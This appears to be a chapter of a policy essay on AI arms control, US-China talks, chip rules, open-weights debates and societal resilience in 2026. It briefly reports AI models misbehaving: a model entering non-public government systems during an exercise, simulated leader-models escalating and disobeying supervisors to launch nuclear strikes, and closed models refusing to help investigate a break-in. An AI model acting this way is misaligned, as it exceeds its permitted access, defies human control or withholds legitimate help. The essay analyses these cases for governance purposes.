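### What inspectors could see

Hostile states have used physical measurements to control weapons. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons each missile gave off. CFC emissions can also be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China without entering a factory.

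Large training runs leave physical evidence. With their cooling, 100,000 advanced chips use about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and sales records can show where the chips went.

Inspectors would have to go inside a site to find out what its chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors could repeat parts of it to check that the fingerprints match. If 5% of a site's chips were working on a secret run, a random sample of 60 chips would include at least one of them 95% of the time.

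Sampling does not help with sites that inspectors have not found, and a fixed limit on computing power becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today will take 12,500 in three years. Fujimoto and Benz point out that negotiations are slow and that AI may advance in the meantime.

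Running agents leaves much less to observe:

| | Large training run | Running 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks | One to a few dozen racks, which can be in different places |
| Power | Often more than 100 megawatts | Roughly 0.1 to 4 megawatts |
| What a treaty might limit | Computing power used to train a model | What agents may do, and how well people review it |
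| Where the evidence is | Chips, power supplies and training records | Permissions, staffing and working habits at thousands of firms |

Even if inspectors found 10,000 agents, they could not tell from the chips alone whether the agents were answering customers' emails or planning cyberattacks, or whether a person was reviewing every important decision or none. To find out, they would have to read the agents' tasks, including firms' trade secrets, and few states would let a rival do that. Each state could inspect its own firms and share the results, but a state that profited from weak review would have a reason to report no problems. A neutral body could plant errors in some firms' files to test whether reviewers caught them, as a domestic regulator could, but only in countries that let it in.

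### Talks in late 2026

In September 2026, U.S. President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical announcements. The two countries also established a regular dialogue on AI, and the first round took place within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

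Such a channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. If a model entered a Chinese ministry's systems in the same way, officials there might suspect the American government, and a quick explanation could calm them.

However, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has publicly defined a reportable incident, named who would staff the channel, or explained what should follow an alert. The agreement therefore binds them to very little. If one government did not report an incident, the other might learn of it only from a victim or a journalist. Even an honest government cannot report incidents that its companies have not disclosed to it, so the channel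 depends on domestic incident-reporting rules.

In November, Bessent said that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

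China has welcomed talks on safety but rejected the American companies' calls for pacing. TechRadar reported that after Amodei's September essay, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition". Amodei had also written that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world, so Chinese leaders could easily read his proposal as a plan to keep China in second place. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI always to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). These positions are compatible, because China might accept common safety rules but refuse a limit on pace that preserved America's lead. Xi's statement is too general to bind anyone or to be checked.

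Britain has proposed a broader agreement. It will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), announced that Burnham would seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
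3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Outsiders could check some of this, such as whether a developer lets in independent experts and how soon it reports an incident that later becomes public. The first guardrail is much harder to check. Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A government could therefore sign in good faith without knowing how to comply.

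G20 declarations are not legally binding, and Burnham's announcement includes no penalties. Britain also wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It will therefore have no such law to offer other countries as a model.

The American chip rule of November 2026 is already in force, but it is not an agreement between states. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, including foreign subsidiaries of Chinese parents. Before the rule, Chinese developers could rent chips abroad that they could not import. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing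 Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

Officials can check contracts and payments, since a data centre has to bill its customers. A Chinese developer might still rent through a front company, or split its order among several data centres so that none provides a "significant" amount.

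The chip rule resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, except that a country could escape those restrictions by joining the treaty. The chip rule applies to Chinese companies whatever safety rules China adopts, so although it may slow Chinese developers, it gives China no reason to restrain them.

### Human control of each other's armies

On 20 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's report of the meeting does not mention this agreement. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had affirmed a narrower principle, that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

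Rival states could go further and each insist that the other's armed forces generally stay under human control. Most arms control requires a government to give up something it wants, but each government already wants to command its own forces, and it is also safer if people who fear war command its rival's. Soldiers can refuse to attack their own people, so human control of an army also gives citizens some protection from their rulers.

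Fujimoto and Benz review experiments that suggest why a rival's automation might be dangerous. In one, five language models played national leaders in simulated conflicts. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In another, with 12 newer models, some disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. The conflicts were simulated and developers have since replaced the models, but a government would still struggle to prove to a rival that its current systems are safer.

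People may be too slow for some decisions. If an officer needs two minutes to approve an interception and a missile will arrive in 90 seconds, a rule requiring approval leaves the target undefended. Some warships already have guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. An agreement requiring human approval would probably have to exempt such defences, and states could then describe much of their other automation as defensive.

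Cheating would also be easy. Inspectors could watch an exercise in which an officer approved every strike, and the army could change the software the next day. Even without cheating, approval might mean little because officers who approve hundreds of targets a day might be no more attentive than the testers in Anthropic's coding study.

A promise of human control is therefore most credible for rare decisions that leave time for thought, such as most uses of nuclear weapons. For other systems, Fujimoto and Benz suggest it may be too early for arms control. They point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of limits. For example, states could tell each other which weapons need a person's approval and announce tests in advance.

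### Chip controls and cooperation

Bessent argues that competition over AI need not affect the agreement on military use. Trump and Xi met on the day the chip rule took effect, which is some evidence for this. But alerts and general promises require little from either side, so the meeting is weak evidence that China would accept inspections while the controls remained.

Chip controls could make inspections harder to agree on. If inspectors counted China's chips, the United States would learn how well its controls were working and where to tighten them. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which do not appear in foreign sales records. Bessent noted that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they could buy with a licence, while China tried to build its own supply.

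Disputes over chips could also end the talks. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) reported that the United States and China were still divided over AI chips and export controls. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Cooperation can also weaken the controls if a government allows more chip sales to keep negotiations going or shares testing methods that help its rival build better models.

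Amodei thinks the two policies can be combined. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies limit its adversaries' access to chips and gain military superiority, while sharing the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the same bargain. His later plan for pacing likewise includes agreements with China. If chip controls lengthened America's lead, American developers would also have more time to spend on safety.

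Like the Montreal Protocol, Amodei's proposed coalition would reward countries that join and penalise those that do not. But joining would require much more. The Protocol required countries to replace some chemicals, while the coalition would promote democracy, which China's leaders may regard as a threat to their rule. They might prefer to stay out and accept the penalties.

A closer copy of the Protocol would offer chips in return for inspections. The United States could license sales to Chinese data centres that admitted international inspectors, and stop further sales to any that turned them away. China would have a reason to accept, and inspectors would see more of its training runs. The United States would have to accept a smaller lead, and would probably have to let the same inspectors into American data centres.

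## The case for keeping access wide and building defences

Licences for frontier models, chip controls and agreements among developers all give somebody the power to decide who may use powerful AI. Critics fear that the public would lose control to whoever holds that power. Rules adopted to keep AI under human control could leave a country as dependent as the one in the earlier example, where a single benevolent company ran every powerful agent.

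The critics' argument has four premises:

1. Restricting powerful AI means that somebody decides who may build or run it.
2. A few firms and officials would make those decisions.
3. The public could not easily make them change course.
4. Society can protect itself well enough while access stays wide.

If all four are true, restrictions take more control from the public than they preserve.

### Who would decide

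Restrictions give different people power over different things:

| Restriction | Who gains power | Over whom |
|---|---|---|
| A person must review each refused bank account | Bank supervisors | Banks |
| Developers must pass safety tests before release | The agency that judges the tests | Developers, and indirectly their customers |
| Companies may not use models from a certain country | Officials, and sellers of the remaining models | Everyone who used the banned models |
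| One careful developer stays ahead of all others | That developer | Everyone |

The case for wide access has little force against the rule on refused accounts, because bank supervisors can enforce that rule without deciding who may download a model. It has more force against limits on models and chips, and the most against a plan that relies on one company.

Vitalik Buterin makes this kind of objection to Plan C, arguing that a small coalition would be making plans for the whole world. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he expects the pressure to stay ahead will reward secrecy and an ever narrower view of who belongs in the coalition. He also doubts promises to share the gains. Such promises might mainly benefit citizens of the developer's country and give people elsewhere no legally binding claim, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik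 Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026).

He suggests splitting a model's weights between jurisdictions. If three countries each held a third, none could run the model alone and any of them could stop it. But one government could block uses that everyone else wanted, and the arrangement would fail if anybody kept a complete copy.

A large coalition might not favour wide access, since most countries could agree to a treaty that severely restricts AI. Buterin's contrast between small and large coalitions is about who agrees to the rules, which is separate from who can have a model.

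Karpf wants government to set the pace of AI development. He believes Amodei is sincere, but notes that Amodei is not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. He expects the company to revise its proposals if they hinder it. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could do much more to enforce existing rules and hold AI companies liable.

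The engineer Jake Gold argues in *An open letter to Dario* (2026) that frontier developers will help write any government rules on AI, because nobody else understands the technical details well enough. He expects each incident to add a rule and no rule ever to be removed, so that only large companies can afford to comply. His claim about expertise is too strong, because government institutes in Britain and the United States already test frontier models and publish results that developers might prefer to keep quiet. But those institutes are small, and the companies can outbid them for staff.

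Officials can also use their power in ways the people affected cannot challenge. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). A company in Brazil that relied on Fable would have lost it because of a decision by a government Brazilians do not elect. Nobody could have taken away an open-weight model the company had already downloaded. This is good evidence for the second and third premises, at least for people outside the country that makes the rules.

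But open weights would not spread power evenly. A few companies own most of the chips, so most people who download a large model still need a cloud company's permission to run it.

### The July 2026 dispute over Chinese models

In July 2026, Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, reportedly led some American officials to consider banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The administration also considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories it suspected of copying American models through distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

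On 24 July, 77 organisations signed a letter defending open weights, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang led the effort, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also signed. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) quotes the head of a start-up association calling a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" that build on open-weights models.

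Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but joined over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory to decline. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that laboratories with closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. The letter's supporters also had interests at stake, since Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models, and Microsoft rents out computing power.

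In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would shield his company from competition but would not stop criminals, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He added that such a ban would not stop an authoritarian government from secretly training a model for its own army.

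Anthropic instead supports keeping advanced chips from China, stopping large-scale distillation, and testing all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed. Masnick (2026) responded in *open weights* that the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". He has a point about Chinese models, because their developers benefit from both American chips and distillation.

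Compulsory tests could also amount to a ban on open-weight models, depending on the standard. If a developer had to show that it could withdraw a dangerous model after release, every open-weight model would fail. If it had to show only that its model added little to the dangers of models already available, an open-weight model six months behind the frontier would often pass. Whoever sets the standard would therefore hold much of the power, and a legislature could require that body to publish its reasons and hear appeals.

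Anthropic and the letter's signatories both wanted targeted legal measures against distillation, and Amodei accepted that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control. They disagreed about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, and wanted tests to settle the question for each kind of danger.

### A law to open every public model

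Gold proposes a law requiring any company that offers an AI model to the public to publish the model's weights. The law would exempt internal and research models, and governments could still have access to unreleased ones. Gold believes this would slow frontier AI development and that companies could not game the law.

Wide access could slow development by reducing the reward for developers. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train and would earn $5 billion before rivals caught up. If any cloud company could sell the same model from the first day, competition might cut those earnings to $500 million, and the developer would not train it. Laboratories in Gan's model similarly slow down when they publish all their findings immediately.

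But the exemption for internal models leaves a large gap. A developer could keep its best model private and sell what the model produced, such as drug designs or finished software, instead of access to it. The company and perhaps its government would then have access to the most powerful AI, while the public had none. Gold's proposal might therefore increase companies' control over the most powerful models, even as it weakened their hold on the market. The law would also give attackers each new public model on the same day as defenders.

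### Defensive acceleration

All these proposals leave open whether society could withstand widely available agents. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, describes a strategy for making this possible. The name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. The strategy is to speed up technology, but prioritise technologies that are better for defence than for attack, and avoid relying on one central defender.

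*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin 2025) applies the case for building defences to a well-known scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. He argues that if the strongest AI could cover the land with factories by 2030, the second strongest could install air filters and sensors in buildings.

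His figures for airborne disease show how several modest defences could combine. Better air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and a stronger immune response by 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity. With all three defences, that number would fall to about 0.8, which is below the level of 1 at which an outbreak starts to shrink.

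This depends heavily on how many people adopt the defences. If only half of transmission happens in buildings with better air, that measure cuts transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4, and each measles patient still infects about two people. A designed pathogen might also spread more easily than measles or go undetected by the sensors.

Buterin is more confident about computer security. He argues that if only an attacker has a very good bug-finding AI, the attacker will find many flaws, but once everyone has one, software makers can find the flaws before release. He admits this is more optimistic than the usual view among security experts. He also wants people to guard against manipulation with an AI on their own devices that acts in their interests and warns them of scams and false claims.

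He calls this "armor the sheep", as opposed to hunting down all the wolves, which would require constant surveillance. His approach works best when no one gets far ahead, so he wants capabilities to spread widely enough to keep a balance of power. But even he, a leading advocate of wide access, wants to slow the arrival of superintelligent AI, preferably through a treaty restricting the most advanced hardware.

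### Time to prepare

Such defences depend on a period that the policy researcher Helen Toner named the adaptation buffer, the time between learning that AI will soon have a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that this period is limited because any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper to reach.

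A permanent ban on a particular ability would therefore have to cover more and more people and machines, becoming more invasive and less effective. Toner proposes using the buffer to prepare, and much of that preparation needs no AI. Governments could help water and power companies rebuild their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and plan how to recover from a large attack.

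Suppose defenders need 12 months to repair a country's water systems, and open-weight models gain the ability to attack them six months after frontier models do. If repairs start only when the first frontier model has the ability, the systems stay exposed for six months. If evaluators foresee the ability four months before it appears, repairs start then, and developers delay its wider release by two months, the repairs finish in time. Toner supports both better forecasting and limited delays like this one.

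Resilience is society's capacity to absorb such shocks and recover from them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that it is the most neglected defence against AI risks and should become central. They consider AI transformative but expect organisations to change slowly. They see alignment as only one of many defences and think institutions need serious reform to keep providing stability.

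In their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor gave an example of why alignment is not enough. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or to victims of fraud. An email filter or a bank's payment checks can stop the fraud, whichever model wrote the message.

Their view that change will be slow also creates a difficulty. If organisations take years to adopt AI, many will take years to adopt defences against it, while a small criminal group has no procurement rules or old computer systems to slow it down.

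Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to resilience. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so how much it can spend on defences depends partly on the success of a company whose products make those defences necessary.

### Cyber defence in autumn 2026

Computer security provided an early test. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the methods were not new, and the centre judged that good security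 practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

This supports the fourth premise, with two reservations. The centre could judge only attacks that somebody had noticed, and many organisations do not follow good practice. The number of attempts also matters, because an organisation that stops 99% of them will have one break-in a year on average if it faces 100 attempts, but ten if it faces 1,000. To keep break-ins at one a year, it would have to stop 99.9%.

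The other test came from PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. Security researchers found two critical flaws while auditing it with OpenAI and Google models, and PHP issued emergency fixes on 21 October, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October, attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had left vulnerable as decoys, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

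Defenders therefore found the flaws first and had just enough time. Because the researchers used closed models, the case supports letting many people use good AI more than it supports publishing weights. Hugging Face's experience in July is better evidence for open weights, since closed models refused to help it investigate the break-in and an open-weight model did help.

A lead for closed models can also help defenders. In early December, after advances in codebreaking, the US government and eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged a rapid move to quantum-resistant encryption. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #197* that such discoveries could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. Replacing encryption across the internet takes years, so the length of that lead matters a great deal.

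### When defence costs too much

Some attacks may have no practical defence. Amodei worries that capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into weapons using widely available materials, while defenders would need years to respond. Even Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, was large and slow compared with a single release of a virus.

Buterin can reply that clean air and early detection work against diseases nobody has identified yet, so people can put them in place before an attack. He adds that even a good chance of an attack partly failing would deter an AI that already held a powerful position. The same risk would deter a state, but perhaps not a small group that wanted only to kill as many people as possible.

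The reply is persuasive about the long run but weak about the years before the equipment is in place, when delaying access to a dangerous ability may be the only protection. The fourth premise is therefore doubtful for biology, though more plausible for routine cyberattacks. This favours limiting only the abilities that tests show take far fewer resources to use than to defend against, while keeping access to other models open.

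### Control that firms give away

Resilience against attackers also doesn't stop firms from handing over control willingly, as when a bank chooses to dismiss its reviewers. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than people can safeguard against the risks. Wide access may speed this up, because cheap models let more firms delegate more work.

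A supporter of resilience could answer that a resilient society must also be able to manage without its agents. Supervisors could require each bank to spend one day a quarter opening accounts without using agents. This would take up less than 2% of each bank's working days, keep some staff in practice and show which banks could no longer do the work.

Drills would help where no minister dared to switch the agents off, because they preserve people's ability to take over. But they don't give anyone a reason to overrule the agents on an ordinary day. Somebody would still have to decide which decisions people should keep making.

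### Asking the public

Wide access lets individuals decide how they use AI, but people also need a way to make decisions about it together. One proposal is a citizens' assembly. Organisers select members of the public by lottery, adjusted so that the group resembles the population. The members hear from experts, discuss the question and make recommendations.

In 2019, two 18-member citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry spent five days considering whether AI should be able to explain its decisions if this made it less accurate. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, found that most jurors preferred accuracy in medical cases such as diagnosing strokes. In recruitment and criminal justice, they generally valued explanations at least as highly as accuracy. A poll asking whether AI is developing "too fast" cannot capture these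 distinctions.

Juries of 18 people can misrepresent the public by chance. If 64% of the public hold a view, a random group of 18 will have a majority for it only 84% of the time, compared with more than 99% for a group of 100.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried a larger but shallower method in 2023. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. About half of their ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own principles. A model Anthropic trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in tests and was about as capable. But participants voted online without deliberating as an assembly would, and Anthropic kept the power to decide what to do with the results.

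Taiwan came closer to a binding decision. In March 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and chose about 450 volunteers to discuss online fraud, including advertisements with AI-generated images of celebrities. Audrey Tang, the minister at the time, reported broad support for making platforms verify advertisers and share liability for victims' losses. That July, the legislature passed a law imposing both requirements on every large platform.

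Few people openly defend fraud, however, and companies would have far more to lose if an assembly recommended slower AI development or compulsory human review. Assemblies have helped with harder disputes, such as abortion in Ireland. A citizens' assembly there recommended reform in 2017, and voters approved it in a referendum the next year. Ireland's parliament had promised in advance to consider the recommendations, and the government had promised to respond to each one. Without similar promises, a government could praise an assembly on AI and ignore its advice.
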